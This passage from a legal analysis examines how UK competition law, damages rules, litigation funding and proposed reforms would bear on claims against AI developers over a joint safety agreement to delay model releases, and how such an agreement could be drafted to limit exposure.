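Developers that fail to prove the section 9 exemption could still argue that the delay protected subscribers from greater harm. Damages compensate claimants for the infringement's overall effect on them, so a benefit to the same people can in principle reduce the award. The defendant must prove that the benefit existed and was closely enough connected with the infringement.

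DAF failed to prove a benefit of this sort. It argued that higher truck prices had reduced demand for truck bodies and trailers, so their makers had cut prices, which saved Royal Mail and BT money. Its economist first estimated that these savings offset 25% of Royal Mail's loss and 51% of BT's, then lowered the figures to 6% and 25% after criticism. The Tribunal accepted that the theory was plausible but allowed no deduction, because the economist's model relied on too many assumptions and too little evidence. DAF could not give a single example of the effect, despite having sold trucks for decades.

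AI developers would need evidence, not just a theory. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost two million subscribers £5.40 each (£10.8 million) but spared one in 200 of them a £1,200 data leak. The developers would say that the £12 million of avoided harm more than offsets the loss. The representative would reply that only 10,000 people avoided a leak, and that the other 1.99 million waited three months for no benefit and are still owed about £10.7 million.

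Both calculations are reasonable. The developers could add that nobody knew in advance whom the leak would harm, so every subscriber received protection worth £6 (a one-in-200 chance of losing £1,200). The representative could answer that Parliament allowed aggregate damages to make loss easier to prove, not to let one class member's good luck offset another's loss. The developers' calculation seems fairer if the records cannot identify whom the leak would have harmed.

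As with the exemption, the developers could count only harm that the agreement itself prevented and that the subscribers would have suffered, so they could not count most of the value of preventing a catastrophe.

Cooperation might also make some models arrive sooner. Felstead notes that sharing safety methods saves developers from duplicating each other's research. If shared tests cut a month from every developer's preparations and the agreement added two months, the net delay would be one month. Developers could prove the time saved more easily than an avoided disaster, because their project records would show how long testing took before and after they began sharing tests.

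### Free users and payment for data

Free users have paid no subscription fee to put into the formula. Gormsen's claim against Meta may show whether they can recover anything. It covers more than 46 million Facebook users and concerns data about their activity outside Facebook, including on Instagram and other companies' websites. The claim is worth about £3 billion, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy of user damages* (2026). That is roughly £65 per user.

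Gormsen's main case is that, without the abuse, Meta would have paid users for this data. Her economist proposes to calculate the payment with a Nash bargaining model, which starts with what each side would have without a deal and divides the additional value from the deal according to their bargaining power. In an invented example, if a user's data would earn the platform £12 a year and the user would want at least £2 for the loss of privacy, the deal creates £10 of value. With equal bargaining power, the user would get £7, which is the £2 plus half of the £10.

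Meta says it would never have paid its users anything, and that no platform of its kind does. In 2025 Gormsen therefore added an alternative claim for "user damages", which are based on what a reasonable person would have charged for permission to use something. *Something for nothing* (Ojukwu and Tweddell, 2026) illustrates the idea with a judge's example from 1914. If someone takes a horse out of its stable without permission and returns it unharmed, the owner has lost no money, but the borrower should still pay for the ride.

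The Tribunal allowed the new claim in September 2025. Meta appealed, arguing that user damages are available only for certain wrongs against property, that competition law does not protect property, and that its users had consented. The Court of Appeal rejected all of these arguments in *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2026), decided in July. The judges thought it at least arguable that consent obtained through unlawful terms is no defence, and that the Tribunal could award user damages if it needed them to provide an adequate remedy. They did not decide whether Gormsen is entitled to any, which the Tribunal will consider at a ten-week trial in October 2028.

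Even if she wins, users of free chatbots would struggle to rely on the result in a claim over a slowdown, because user damages are payment for something the defendant took, and a delay takes nothing from them. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), a contract case that the Court of Appeal quoted at length. Confidential information is an asset that someone can misuse. But when a company breaks a promise not to compete, the other side may lose profits, and if it loses none, it is hard to see what else it has lost.

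Free users would have a better argument if the developers had also agreed on how to use people's conversations for training, because the users could then say that competition would have produced better terms for their data. But the appeal concerned abuse of dominance, so users would first have to persuade the Tribunal that the same remedy is available for an anticompetitive agreement.

### Business customers and pass-on

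A business that pays too much for AI may recover some of the money by raising its own prices. Lawyers call this pass-on, and it affects who can claim. If a software company paid £100,000 too much for access to a model and passed on £60,000 of it, the company lost £40,000 and its customers lost £60,000. (This ignores any sales it lost by charging more.)

The *Competition Act 1998* makes it difficult for defendants to contest who bore an overcharge, whether the claimant bought directly or indirectly. When a direct buyer sues, the defendant must prove that the buyer passed the overcharge on, and how much of it. When an indirect buyer sues, the buyer must prove the infringement, the overcharge to the direct buyer, and that it bought the product or something containing the product. The Tribunal must then presume that some of the overcharge reached the indirect buyer, unless the defendant proves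 otherwise.

DAF argued that Royal Mail had recovered the cost of its trucks through the price of stamps, and that BT had done so through telephone line rental. Two of the Tribunal's three members rejected this, and the third, an economist, dissented. The majority required a close causal link between the overcharge and a particular price increase. It was not enough that an economist might expect a business to recover all its costs eventually. DAF appealed and lost, according to Clifford Chance's *In It for the Long Haul* (2024).

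A bank that uses AI to summarise documents resembles Royal Mail, because the cost is a tiny part of its budget and nobody could trace it to the price of a mortgage. But for a start-up that resells a chatbot under its own name, model access may be the largest cost, and its contracts might even adjust its prices automatically when that cost changes. The developers could probably prove pass-on in that case, and the start-up's customers would then have the better claim.

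Customers further down the supply chain also bring claims for cartel overcharges. The Tribunal has allowed buyers of haulage services to serve a proposed £436 million class action on the truck maker Scania, according to Law360's *Haulage Buyers Win OK To Serve £436M Scania Cartel Claim*. The buyers say they overpaid for haulage because of the truck cartel.

The rules on pass-on work less well when the loss is one of quality. The Act defines an overcharge as paying a higher price than the buyer would have paid without the infringement. A business that paid the usual price for a weaker model may not have been able to raise its own prices, and may instead have lost sales or spent more on staff. Its customers might have received a worse product at the same price. The rules do not clearly cover this situation, so indirect buyers might have to prove every step without the help of a presumption.

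### Lost profits and lost chances for excluded rivals

A developer jointly refused access to computing power would claim the profits it would have made with that access. The Legal 500's *What types of conduct and causes of action can be relied upon* notes that claimants who say a dominant company shut them out of a market often seek profits from business opportunities they were denied. A developer shut out by an agreement would calculate its loss in much the same way. It would forecast its revenue with computing power, deduct the costs it would have had, and compare the result with its actual profit.

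The forecast would be the weak point, because many AI start-ups have never made a profit. In *2 Travel v Cardiff City Transport* (2012), Cardiff City Transport had run loss-making bus services to drive 2 Travel, a smaller rival, out of business, and 2 Travel collapsed. The Tribunal found that 2 Travel would have failed anyway, and awarded only about £34,000 for lost profits. An excluded AI developer would need signed contracts, committed investors or a working product to avoid a similar result.

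Some losses depend on what other people would have decided. Under *Allied Maples* (1995), claimants must prove that they themselves would probably have taken the opportunity, but they only need to show a real chance that someone else would have agreed. The court then reduces the damages to reflect that chance. If an excluded developer had a 30% chance of winning a contract that would have earned it £20 million, it could claim £6 million. This approach suits start-ups, whose value often depends on a few uncertain deals.

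An excluded developer that sues alone can also ask for exemplary damages, which punish the defendant. Parliament lifted the ban on these damages in individual claims from January 2025 but kept it for collective proceedings, as Better Regulation's *Exemplary damages* explains. Judges award them rarely, mainly when a defendant calculated that breaking the law would earn it more than it would have to pay. In *2 Travel* they came to £60,000, almost twice the lost profits. Messages in which developers compared the value of removing a competitor with the likely cost of a lawsuit would be very damaging evidence against them.

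### Who pays

Because each participant is normally liable for the whole loss, a representative owed £240 million by four developers could collect all of it from one of them, even one with only a tenth of the subscribers. That company could seek contributions from the others, but at its own cost and risk. A developer's exposure therefore depends on the size of the whole market rather than on its own sales.

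The *Competition Act 1998* makes two exceptions. The first is for a small or medium-sized company that had less than 5% of the market throughout the infringement, if full liability would destroy it. It has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers. It loses this protection if it led the infringement, coerced others into it, or had broken competition law before. The second is for a company that reports a cartel and receives full immunity from fines. It owes damages to its own customers and suppliers, and to others only if they cannot recover fully from the remaining participants.

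The second exception could make a safety agreement unstable. If the developers began to doubt that their slowdown was lawful, the first to report it could escape a fine and most of the damages, leaving the others to pay for the harm caused by all of them.

### Injunctions that could end the agreement

Claimants can also ask for an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. Section 47D of the *Competition Act 1998* allows injunctions in collective proceedings, and section 47A allows individual claimants to seek them in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

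An injunction could end the agreement by forbidding the developers to coordinate their release dates, but it could not guarantee faster releases. The Tribunal would be unlikely to order any developer to release a model, so each could still hold its own back. They might not do so, however, since they would have made the agreement because none of them wanted to wait alone.

A final injunction comes after trial, which might be years after the agreement began and possibly after it expired, but an interim injunction can take effect within weeks. In deciding whether to grant an interim injunction, the judge asks whether there is a serious issue to try, whether damages would be an adequate remedy, and which side would suffer more if the order turned out to be wrong. Subscribers would probably fail on the second question, because money can fully compensate each of them for a £4.80 loss.

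An excluded developer about to run out of computing power would have a much stronger application. In *Dahabshiil v Barclays* (2013), Barclays had decided to close a money transfer company's account because of concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing. The company argued that this was an abuse of dominance and that it could not operate without a bank. The High Court ordered Barclays to keep serving the company until trial, even though the bank had acted alone and its concerns were about public safety.

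AI developers could try to distinguish that case by showing that the excluded firm's model posed a specific danger. If test results suggested that the model helped people make weapons, a judge might refuse to restore the firm's computing power, or restore it only if the firm agreed to restrictions on its use. General concern about firms that do not follow the rules in Annex B would be much less persuasive. The Tribunal could also keep the useful parts of an agreement, such as by letting developers keep sharing test results while forbidding them to delay releases together. Developers could make that easier by putting the two commitments in separate clauses that do not depend on each other.

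## Paying for a claim: funding, past outcomes and proposed reforms

A collective claim poses little threat to AI developers unless someone will fund it, however strong its legal arguments. Claimants' budgets in collective cases are often £20 million or more, according to Legal Futures' *Government set to allow DBAs in opt-out collective actions*. Members of an opt-out class pay none of this, so someone else has to fund the case and may wait five years to learn whether they will get their money back.

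### Funders, insurers and the losing side's bill

The money usually comes from a litigation funder, a company that pays for a case and makes a profit if the case succeeds but gets nothing if it fails. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (CPO Application)* (2026) describes in unusual detail the funding of Which?'s claim against Apple over iCloud storage. Litigation Capital Management (LCM) agreed to provide just over £30 million. It would pay a quarter of the first £14.5 million itself and take the other three quarters from a fund of outside investors' money. LCM would have to provide everything above £14.5 million itself unless it found new investors.

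The representative also needs protection against the other side's costs, since the loser normally pays much of the winner's bill. This liability can arise as early as the certification stage. When the Tribunal refused to certify Christine Riefa's claim, it held that Apple and Amazon could recover their reasonable costs of opposing certification, although Amazon had to pay some of her side's costs, according to New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2025).

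Many representatives are companies with no money of their own, so they rely on "after-the-event" insurance, which a claimant buys once a dispute has begun. Which?'s policy covers up to £15 million of Apple's costs and limits the insurers' ability to avoid paying. Without such a policy, a representative would struggle to convince the Tribunal that it could pay the defendants' costs if it lost.

A costs order can still exceed the insurance. This happened in one of LCM's cases and contributed to its A$112 million loss in the second half of 2025, according to Legal Futures' *Litigation funder announces huge loss after cases fail*. The risk would be greater in a claim over an AI safety agreement than in the iCloud claim, because four developers could each hire their own lawyers and economists. The Tribunal can refuse to make the loser pay for duplicated work, but an insurer would probably set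 a premium that allows for the chance that it won't.

If the claim succeeds, the funder wants to be paid before class members. In April 2025 the Court of Appeal held, in another case against Apple, that the Tribunal may allow this. In October 2025 the Supreme Court refused Apple permission to appeal, according to the law firm Charles Lyndon's *Supreme Court refuses Apple permission to appeal in Gutmann v Apple* (2025). But the Tribunal has discretion, so a funder signing the contract cannot be certain how much it will receive or when.

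### What PACCAR changed

Until 2023, funders commonly took a percentage of the damages. In *PACCAR* (2023), which arose from the truck cartel, the Supreme Court held by four to one that such a funding contract is a damages-based agreement, meaning one that pays a provider of legal or claims management services according to how much the client recovers. The majority read "claims management services" to include financing a case, even if the funder does not manage it. Because the law makes damages-based agreements unenforceable in opt-out proceedings, a representative who won could have refused to pay the funder.

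Funders rewrote their contracts so that their return depended on how much they had spent. Suppose a funder spends £20 million on a case. A 30% share of the damages would give it £60 million from a £200 million award but only £15 million from a £50 million award. A contract for three times its spending would entitle it to £60 million in both cases, though it could not collect more than the award. The Court of Appeal accepted in *Sony v Neill* (2025) that contracts based on a multiple of spending are not damages-based agreements.

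Funding continued after *PACCAR*, but the contracts now used give funders worse incentives. BCLP's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports the criticism that a funder paid this way has more interest in the size and cost of a case than in its merits. These contracts also take a larger share of smaller awards, which would disadvantage anyone bringing a modest claim over a delayed AI model.

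Parliament appears not to have passed any legislation to reverse or soften the *PACCAR* ruling by early December 2026. A bill to reverse it lapsed when the 2024 general election was called, and in June 2025 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil litigation, recommended new legislation. On 17 December 2025 the government announced that it would legislate to reduce the ruling's effects and introduce "proportionate regulation" of funders. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, repeated the commitment in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Proceedings* (2026). In July 2026 the *Law Gazette* reported that the government had still not responded to the Council's recommendations.

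Solicitors may face new rules on third-party funding sooner. Mayer Brown's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) notes that the solicitors' regulator has been consulting separately on how solicitors use and arrange such funding.

### How Which?'s funder got into trouble

The iCloud claim also shows that a funder's finances can come into doubt after it has agreed to back a claim. In its annual report of October 2025, LCM, the funder, disclosed "material uncertainty" about whether it could stay in business, because further defeats might put it in breach of its loan terms. Apple argued that Which? should not be allowed to run the claim with such a funder.

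The Tribunal disagreed in April 2026. It said that Which? did not need at that stage to have secured enough money to reach the end of the trial, and it accepted the directors' statement that LCM's lender was likely to keep supporting it. It also noted that LCM's parent company still had more assets than debts. In an earlier case against mobile phone networks with the same funder, the representative's side had estimated that it could find a replacement funder within three to five months.

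The Tribunal made the funding contract harder for the funder, LCM, to end. LCM could originally withdraw if it reasonably considered the claim's merits "no longer satisfactory" or the claim no longer economically viable. Under the new wording, it had to take independent legal and expert advice before withdrawing, and to compare the claim with the assessment it made when it signed. This protects the class if the funder changes its mind, but does little if the funder runs out of money.

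By June 2026 the Tribunal had approved Which?'s claim against Apple, which Claims Journal's *UK Tribunal Gives Go Ahead For $4B Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) valued at £3 billion. Which?'s estimates in the April judgment total about £1.7 billion to £2.2 billion with interest. In September, Litigation Capital Management's *Full year results for the year ended June 2026* disclosed a loss of A$165.7 million and debts that exceeded its assets by A$53.6 million. The company would finish its existing cases but take no new ones. Rose's *Listed litigation funder goes into run-off after string of losses* (2026) reported that it had lost seven of its last eight cases.

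In October the Tribunal ordered the withdrawal of part of the iCloud claim because Which? had funding difficulties, according to Law360's *Consumer Group Drops Part Of $3B Apple Claim Over Funding*. The same month, a party to a collective action in the Tribunal tried to end its contract with Litigation Capital Management over an alleged breach. In *Termination Notice on Funded Collective Action*, the company disputes the party's right to do so and does not name the case.

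Which? has brought a claim on behalf of some 38.5 million people and is about as credible a representative as the regime has. If it can lose part of a case this way, a new company set up to sue AI developers could lose its entire case. Defendants know this and may see a reason to make a case slow and expensive when the funder looks weak.

Funding for claims may still be available despite one company's troubles. Law360's *Litigation Funders' Retreat Signals Shift To Private Credit* suggests that investors may be changing how they finance claims rather than losing interest in them. Private lenders could replace some specialist funders, though they might well prefer funding a range of cases to funding a single novel one.

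### What earlier claims produced

Funders will look at what earlier collective claims have paid. The figures in the table are approximate, and the costs column is blank where there is no reliable total.

| Claim | Sum claimed | Result | Costs and funding | Money for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Merricks v Mastercard* | £9 billion to £14 billion | Settled for £200 million | About £46 million to cover the funder's spending, plus a profit | £100 million set aside |
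| *Gutmann*, South Western rail fares | £93 million, with a related claim | Settled for up to £25 million | More than £10 million to lawyers, the funder and others | £216,000 |
| *Gutmann*, other train companies | Partly included above | Lost at trial | | Nothing |
| *McLaren*, vehicle shipping | £150 million | Settled | | £56 million to distribute |
| *Which? v Qualcomm* | £480 million | Withdrawn after evidence at trial | | Nothing |
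| *Le Patourel v BT* | £1.3 billion | Lost at trial | | Nothing |
| *Kent v Apple* | £1.5 billion | Won, but Apple is seeking to appeal | Apple ordered to pay Kent's costs | Nothing yet |
| *Which? v Apple* (iCloud) | £1.7 billion to £2.2 billion, with interest | Certified, then partly withdrawn | £30 million budget and £15 million of insurance | Nothing yet |

The Mastercard settlement was worth about 2% of even the lower estimate of the claim. Innsworth, which funded the claim, opposed the deal because it thought Merricks had settled for far too little, and it started an arbitration against him personally. Mastercard had agreed to cover some of his costs if Innsworth did so. The Tribunal approved the settlement anyway and allowed Innsworth a total of roughly one and a half times what it had spent.

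Innsworth then applied for judicial review, in which a court considers whether a public body acted lawfully. It argued broadly that the Tribunal had given too little weight to the funding contract and misunderstood how much profit the payment represented. BCLP described the challenge in August 2026 and reported no ruling. Whatever the result, other funders have learned that a representative can accept a low offer over their objections, and that the Tribunal can then decide what they earn.

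The rail settlement was also embarrassing, but because so little of the money reached passengers. Justin Gutmann, a consumer campaigner, had complained that train companies did not do enough to sell cheaper tickets to passengers whose travelcards already covered part of the journey. According to BCLP, fewer than 1% of eligible passengers claimed money from the South Western settlement. For every £1 that reached passengers, the lawyers, the funder and others received more than £46.

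Chatbot subscribers should be much easier to pay than train passengers. The train company could not know who had bought which ticket years earlier, but an AI developer has a record of what each subscriber paid and could refund many subscribers directly. A representative who arranged these refunds could expect far more than 1% of the class to be paid, and could better answer defendants' objection that only lawyers would benefit.

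The vehicle-shipping claim did better than most. Mark McLaren sued shipping companies that had fixed the price of carrying new cars to Europe. In September 2026 the Tribunal called the plan for distributing £56 million "fair, reasonable and practical", according to Law360's *CAT Says £56M Cartel Distribution Plan Maximizes Take-Up*. McLaren could rely on a European Commission decision that the cartel existed, so his funder did not have to risk money on proving it. An AI claim without an equivalent decision would be a riskier investment.

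That risk can materialise late, as it did in *Qualcomm*. Which? alleged that the chipmaker's licensing practices had raised the price of Apple and Samsung phones for about 29 million people. It withdrew the claim only after witnesses had given evidence in autumn 2025, having concluded that it would probably lose. By then its backers had paid nearly all the costs of a trial.

Kent's victory, if it survives, may encourage funders more than all the failures discourage them. Her funder, Vannin, and her law firm are also behind a related claim over Google's app store, according to Legal Futures' *Apple users set for damages after first trial win for collective action*. A funder that has paid for economists and documents in one case can reuse some of that work in the next. Nobody has done this work for a claim over slower AI development, so the first funder would pay for all of it.

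### The July 2026 proposals

On 17 July 2026 the Department for Business and Trade proposed making weak claims harder to bring and good ones easier to fund. It had received about 100 responses to its review of the regime. Some respondents stressed access to justice, while others worried about the burden on business.

The government thinks the Tribunal certifies too many speculative claims. *Merricks* requires the Tribunal to assess suitability by comparing collective claims with individual ones. The government wants it to consider instead whether a claim is suitable in absolute terms, including its prospects of success. The Tribunal would also give more weight to costs and benefits, and check that there is enough evidence to assess aggregate damages.

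The proposed test could hurt subscribers more than the *Evans* ruling did. Under *Evans*, a weak claim by subscribers can survive if joining an opt-in case is impractical for them. Under the proposed test, developers could argue that a claim was too weak, or too poor value for money, to proceed at all. They would do best to challenge the percentage of value lost, because most of the evidence for it would be in their own files. Claimants who needed those files would struggle to pass a strict test applied before disclosure.

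The Tribunal is already moving in this direction. In early 2026 it refused to certify Waterside's claim against salmon producers, and recognised that costs and benefits could be a decisive reason for refusal. Press reports had valued the claim at about £382 million for some 44 million people, or less than £9 each.

The main attraction for funders is the government's proposal to end the ban on damages-based agreements in opt-out cases, which would let lawyers work for a percentage of the winnings and share the risk. Legal Futures reports that the Australian state of Victoria, which allowed contingency fees in class actions in 2020, influenced the government. Funding rates there fell and claimants received more. Ending the ban would remove one of the safeguards that ministers promised in 2013.

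The Tribunal would also indicate at certification whether a funder's proposed return was reasonable. Funders would normally receive their money when the Tribunal awarded damages or approved a settlement, without waiting to see how many people claimed. BCLP doubts the early indication would give much certainty if the Tribunal based it on the sum claimed, because the Mastercard case settled for far less than the claimants sought.

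Several smaller proposals would change the cost of a case. Jones Day's *UK Government Proposes Targeted Reforms to the Competition Redress and Enforcement Landscape* lists filing fees linked to the size of the claim, costs budgets for both sides, and penalties for running up costs unreasonably. The Tribunal could order mediation, and a party that rejected a good settlement offer could automatically owe more of the costs.

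Defendants might also have to help contact and pay their customers, which would suit a subscription business. Unclaimed damages could go to Which? alongside or instead of the Access to Justice Foundation.

Two other proposals would affect AI developers even if nobody funded a claim. One would let the CMA order companies to compensate their customers, perhaps based on an assumed overcharge. BCLP expects the CMA to use this power mainly where a collective claim would have been impractical or too small to bring. The other would protect the first company to report a cartel that the CMA was not already investigating from all damages claims, unless the victims could not recover their losses from the other participants. This would give developers more reason to report a safety agreement of doubtful legality.

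The government did not propose to extend the regime beyond competition law or limit it to follow-on claims, so a standalone claim over an AI agreement would still be possible.

### Reactions and what has happened since

Business groups welcomed the stricter certification test but opposed the help for funders. Seema Kennedy of the lobby group Fair Civil Justice told the *Law Gazette* that certification should be "a genuine filter against speculative claims" and objected to new financial incentives for lawyers and funders. The rail settlement lends her objection some support.

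Claimant lawyers took roughly the opposite view. David Greene, co-president of the Collective Redress Lawyers Association, called the package "measured and sensible" and welcomed more funding, but said the higher bar would considerably increase the burden on representatives. Hausfeld (2025), the claimant law firm in *Kent*, had argued during the earlier review that restricting access to opt-out claims would leave the UK behind countries such as Canada and Australia.

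Jeremy Marshall of Winward Litigation Finance, a funder with an interest in the reforms, said the proposals might take funding and access to justice "a couple of steps back", according to Solicitors Journal's *Changes to collective actions regime raise concerns over access to justice*. A harder certification test means a funder spends more before knowing whether the case will proceed.

The class representatives' network, which Walter Merricks chairs, said in response to the 2025 review that reform should give priority to monitoring defendants' costs, according to Litigation Funding's *Collective response* (2025). This seems a fair point about any case against large technology companies, because the more they spend, the more insurance a representative has to buy and the larger a claim must be to justify that cost.

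The consultation closed on 25 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced its decisions by early December. According to the *Law Gazette*, much would depend on a new lord chancellor whose views on the subject were unknown. Changes to the certification test would probably need legislation, so they are unlikely to affect a claim filed in the next few months.

A separate project could open another route for subscribers. In April 2026 the Law Commission, an independent law reform body, began to consider opt-out class actions for breaches of consumer law. It asked for initial views by 30 October and can only recommend changes, as Osborne Clarke explains. The project will cover the risks of such actions as well as the benefits, and Parliament rejected attempts to introduce them in 2024, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Law Commission to consider introduction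 of opt out consumer class actions regime*.

If a consumer regime emerged, subscribers who had paid for promised improvements that never came could perhaps sue for misleading advertising. They would not have to prove an agreement between developers, which could make the case much cheaper.

### Would anyone fund the £24 million or the £240 million claim?

Respondents to the government's review suggested that a claim now has to be worth about £500 million to attract a funder. A strong case might be an exception to this rule of thumb, but both AI examples are well below it. The short delay cost five million subscribers £24 million, and the long slowdown cost them £240 million.

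The calculation below assumes that the case costs £20 million to run and that the contract entitles the funder to three times that amount. It leaves out interest and any costs the developers have to repay.

| | Short delay | Long slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sum claimed | £24 million | £240 million |
| Award if the Tribunal accepts half the claim | £12 million | £120 million |
| Funder's entitlement under its contract | £60 million | £60 million |
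| Left for the class | Nothing | £60 million |
| Subscribers needed for a £500 million claim at the same loss each | 104 million | 10.4 million |

The £24 million claim would almost certainly not get commercial funding, because even full damages would barely cover its budget. To reach £500 million at £4.80 each, the class would need more members than the UK has people. The Tribunal might also refuse to certify the claim after weighing its costs and benefits. If one subscriber in twenty collected the full loss, the class would receive £1.2 million from a case that cost £20 million. Direct refunds would get more of the money to subscribers but could not make the claim profitable.

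Damages-based agreements would not solve the problem either. A law firm that took 30% of the full £24 million would receive £7.2 million for years of work. Subscribers would have a better chance of compensation if the CMA found an infringement and used its proposed power to order refunds.

**The £240 million claim** is harder to judge. On paper there is enough money for everyone, but the funder cannot count on winning. If it received £60 million from a successful case and nothing from a failed one, it would break even with a one in three chance of success. It also has to wait. Money that could earn 15% a year elsewhere would double in five years, which raises the required chance to about two in three. (The real figure would be somewhat lower, because funders pay in stages.)

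Few funders would put the chances of an untested claim that high. They would also worry about a low settlement. The funder in this example needs £60 million, a quarter of the sum claimed, before the class receives anything. The same amount would be only 12% of a £500 million claim, which helps to explain why funders want large claims.

A standalone claim for £240 million would therefore probably not attract funding in late 2026 if it rested on public statements and a theory about slower progress. It might attract funding if the developers had signed the agreement, if someone had leaked their release schedules, or if the CMA or a foreign authority had already done much of the investigation. An infringement decision by the CMA would help most.

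A representative could also increase the value of the claim. Three years' interest would bring it to almost £300 million, and adding business customers or the subscribers of developers outside the agreement might bring it close to £500 million. But each addition would give the defendants another point to contest, and large businesses might have to opt in.

Some backers don't need a profit. Legal Futures noted that the Home Office funds a collective claim in which it is the largest class member, and a large business that depended on AI might do the same. A wealthy opponent of slowing AI down might also fund a claim, and would care more about an injunction than about the damages. Such a backer could make it possible to start even the £24 million claim. The Tribunal would still check whether the representative had a conflict of interest.

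An excluded rival has more options. The ban on damages-based agreements covers only opt-out proceedings, so a developer suing alone over a joint access refusal can already offer its lawyers a share of the winnings. It can also ask for the Tribunal's fast-track procedure, which aims for a trial within about six months and caps the costs that the loser pays, though a dispute over frontier AI safety may be too complicated to qualify. Even without the fast track, a claim for one company's lost business does not require notifying millions of people, and its budget could be far less than £20 million.

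Developers could later face a claim that nobody will fund today, because subscribers would still have years to sue after a slowdown ended. If Parliament allows damages-based agreements in that time, or documents from *Buist* become public, a funder could back a claim that it would have turned down in 2026.

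## Designing a joint safety agreement to limit exposure to damages claims

When developers draft a safety agreement, they settle many of the facts a later claim would depend on, such as who can delay a model, for how long, and what competitors learn about each other's plans. Good drafting cannot prevent a claim, but it can make an infringement harder to prove and reduce the loss. A clause promising that the parties will comply with competition law gives very little protection, because the Tribunal looks at what the agreement does.

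### Whether the companies need an agreement

A cautious developer can publish its own rule for when it will withhold a model, and its competitors can publish theirs. If each company decides independently, a claim under the Chapter I prohibition fails at the first step because there is no coordination to challenge.

Felstead's 2025 paper compares this option with three others, using coordinated pausing, a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, and the other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models too. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds. The four versions differ in what makes the developers pause.

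| Version | Why developers pause | Felstead's view under American law | Probable position in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern | No infringement if the companies do not coordinate their decisions |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with each other | Considerable risk | Restriction by object, so the exemption is the main defence |
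| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Still risky, but objective tests by an independent auditor would help | Probably still coordination, with a better case for the exemption |
| Pausing requirement | The law obliges them to | No violation | No infringement if UK law imposes the duty |

Competitors can coordinate through a go-between, so separate contracts with one auditor may not be safe. In litigation over the football shirt cartel, the Court of Appeal accepted in 2006 that retailers had coordinated prices through their supplier. The go-between can also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised a cartel's meetings, even though the consultancy did not sell the products concerned.

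Separate commitments protect less against a race than a joint agreement does, because a company can rewrite its policy the week a competitor releases a better model, and nobody can hold it to the old one. A company can make its commitment somewhat firmer without contacting competitors by tying it to an outside event, such as a published warning from the AI Security Institute.

In disclosure, a claimant would look for signs that the companies had written their policies together, such as drafts they had exchanged, an agreed publication date, or a message offering to announce one policy if a competitor announced another.

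### Who sets the rule

If separate promises are too weak, the companies need a common rule. They know most about the models and could write it quickly, but competitors would then be deciding together when each may sell its product. A standards body with a majority of outsiders would make an accusation of collusion less convincing and give the developers a better chance of using the legitimate objective defence. It would not remove the risk, because the prohibition also covers decisions by associations.

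The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for AI safety, shows why membership matters. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports independent safety research through a fund, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary arrangement for members to share information. These activities raise few problems, but a Forum rule on when companies may release models would look like a rule made by six competitors.

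One solution is to let the companies submit evidence about dangerous faults while people who do not work for them vote on the pass mark. This would be slower, and outsiders might take months to understand a danger that a developer's own staff had spotted in a week. The arrangement would also fail if the voters were not independent in practice. Emails might show that the companies had settled the pass mark beforehand, or that sales staff had asked for one that suited a planned launch.

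Governments can also set the rule, but official encouragement does not make an agreement lawful, as the Irish beef processors found. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes a current American example, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. The White House expects developers to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations by 31 December, and to establish internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

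These are relatively safe subjects for a joint commitment. A company can do all four and still build and sell whatever it likes, so a claimant would struggle to identify a restriction.

### Who may join

An agreement that any developer can join on objective terms is harder for an excluded rival to challenge. It should state its entry conditions, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and give reasons for any refusal. Developers that stay outside should be able to take the same tests, and members should remain free to supply those developers.

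Wide membership strengthens a claim by subscribers, however, because customers have fewer alternatives when more developers accept a restriction. The drafter can reduce this conflict by opening the research and testing to everyone but restricting only developers whose models have failed a test.

The leading developers are probably too large to rely on market share thresholds. A standing UK exemption for joint research and development covers competitors only up to a combined share of 25%, and generally excludes agreements that limit output. American guidelines, withdrawn in December 2024, treated many collaborations with a share of up to 20% as safe. They also protected research if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. Felstead accepts that probably neither limit would help the leading AI companies.

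Open membership creates a safety risk because some findings could be used to cause harm. A report on how to strip the safeguards from a model should go only to companies that can keep it secret. The agreement can require members to meet a security standard before they receive such reports, provided that a small developer could realistically meet the standard. If the members rejected an applicant on security grounds, messages about its low prices or rapid growth would suggest that security was an excuse.

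### What the companies tell each other

A company that knows a competitor's plans will struggle to prove that it ignored them, so the agreement should list what members may share. The list could include the nature of a fault, how to test for it, and what fixed it. It should exclude launch dates, prices, customers and computing capacity.

For example, a developer could report that "a model under test gave usable instructions for making a toxin, and this filter stopped it". That would help other safety teams without telling them much about the developer's business. If the developer instead reported that "our spring model failed the toxin test and will not be ready before June", it would reveal to competitors the earliest its model could launch.

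An independent body could receive the reports, remove names and dates, and pass on the rest. This makes a concerted practice harder to prove, but safety teams lose context and may not be able to judge how serious a fault is without knowing what kind of model had it. The agreement could let the body send urgent warnings immediately, as long as the warnings describe the danger and don't mention the launch.

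Joint testing of unreleased models is harder to manage. Felstead regrets that OpenAI and Anthropic left it out of their 2025 exercise, but notes that access to a private model may let a competitor infer sensitive information. A tester who sees that a competitor's next model writes excellent code learns something about that competitor's strategy, even if nobody mentions a release date. Developers could assign the testing to staff who have no part in product decisions, but this would tie up scarce safety researchers, and small companies might not have enough of them.

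The most damaging document would show that the exchanged information reached the people who plan products. If a product manager wrote "they won't launch before June, so we have time", that message would give claimants the link between the exchange and the company's conduct, which they usually struggle to find.

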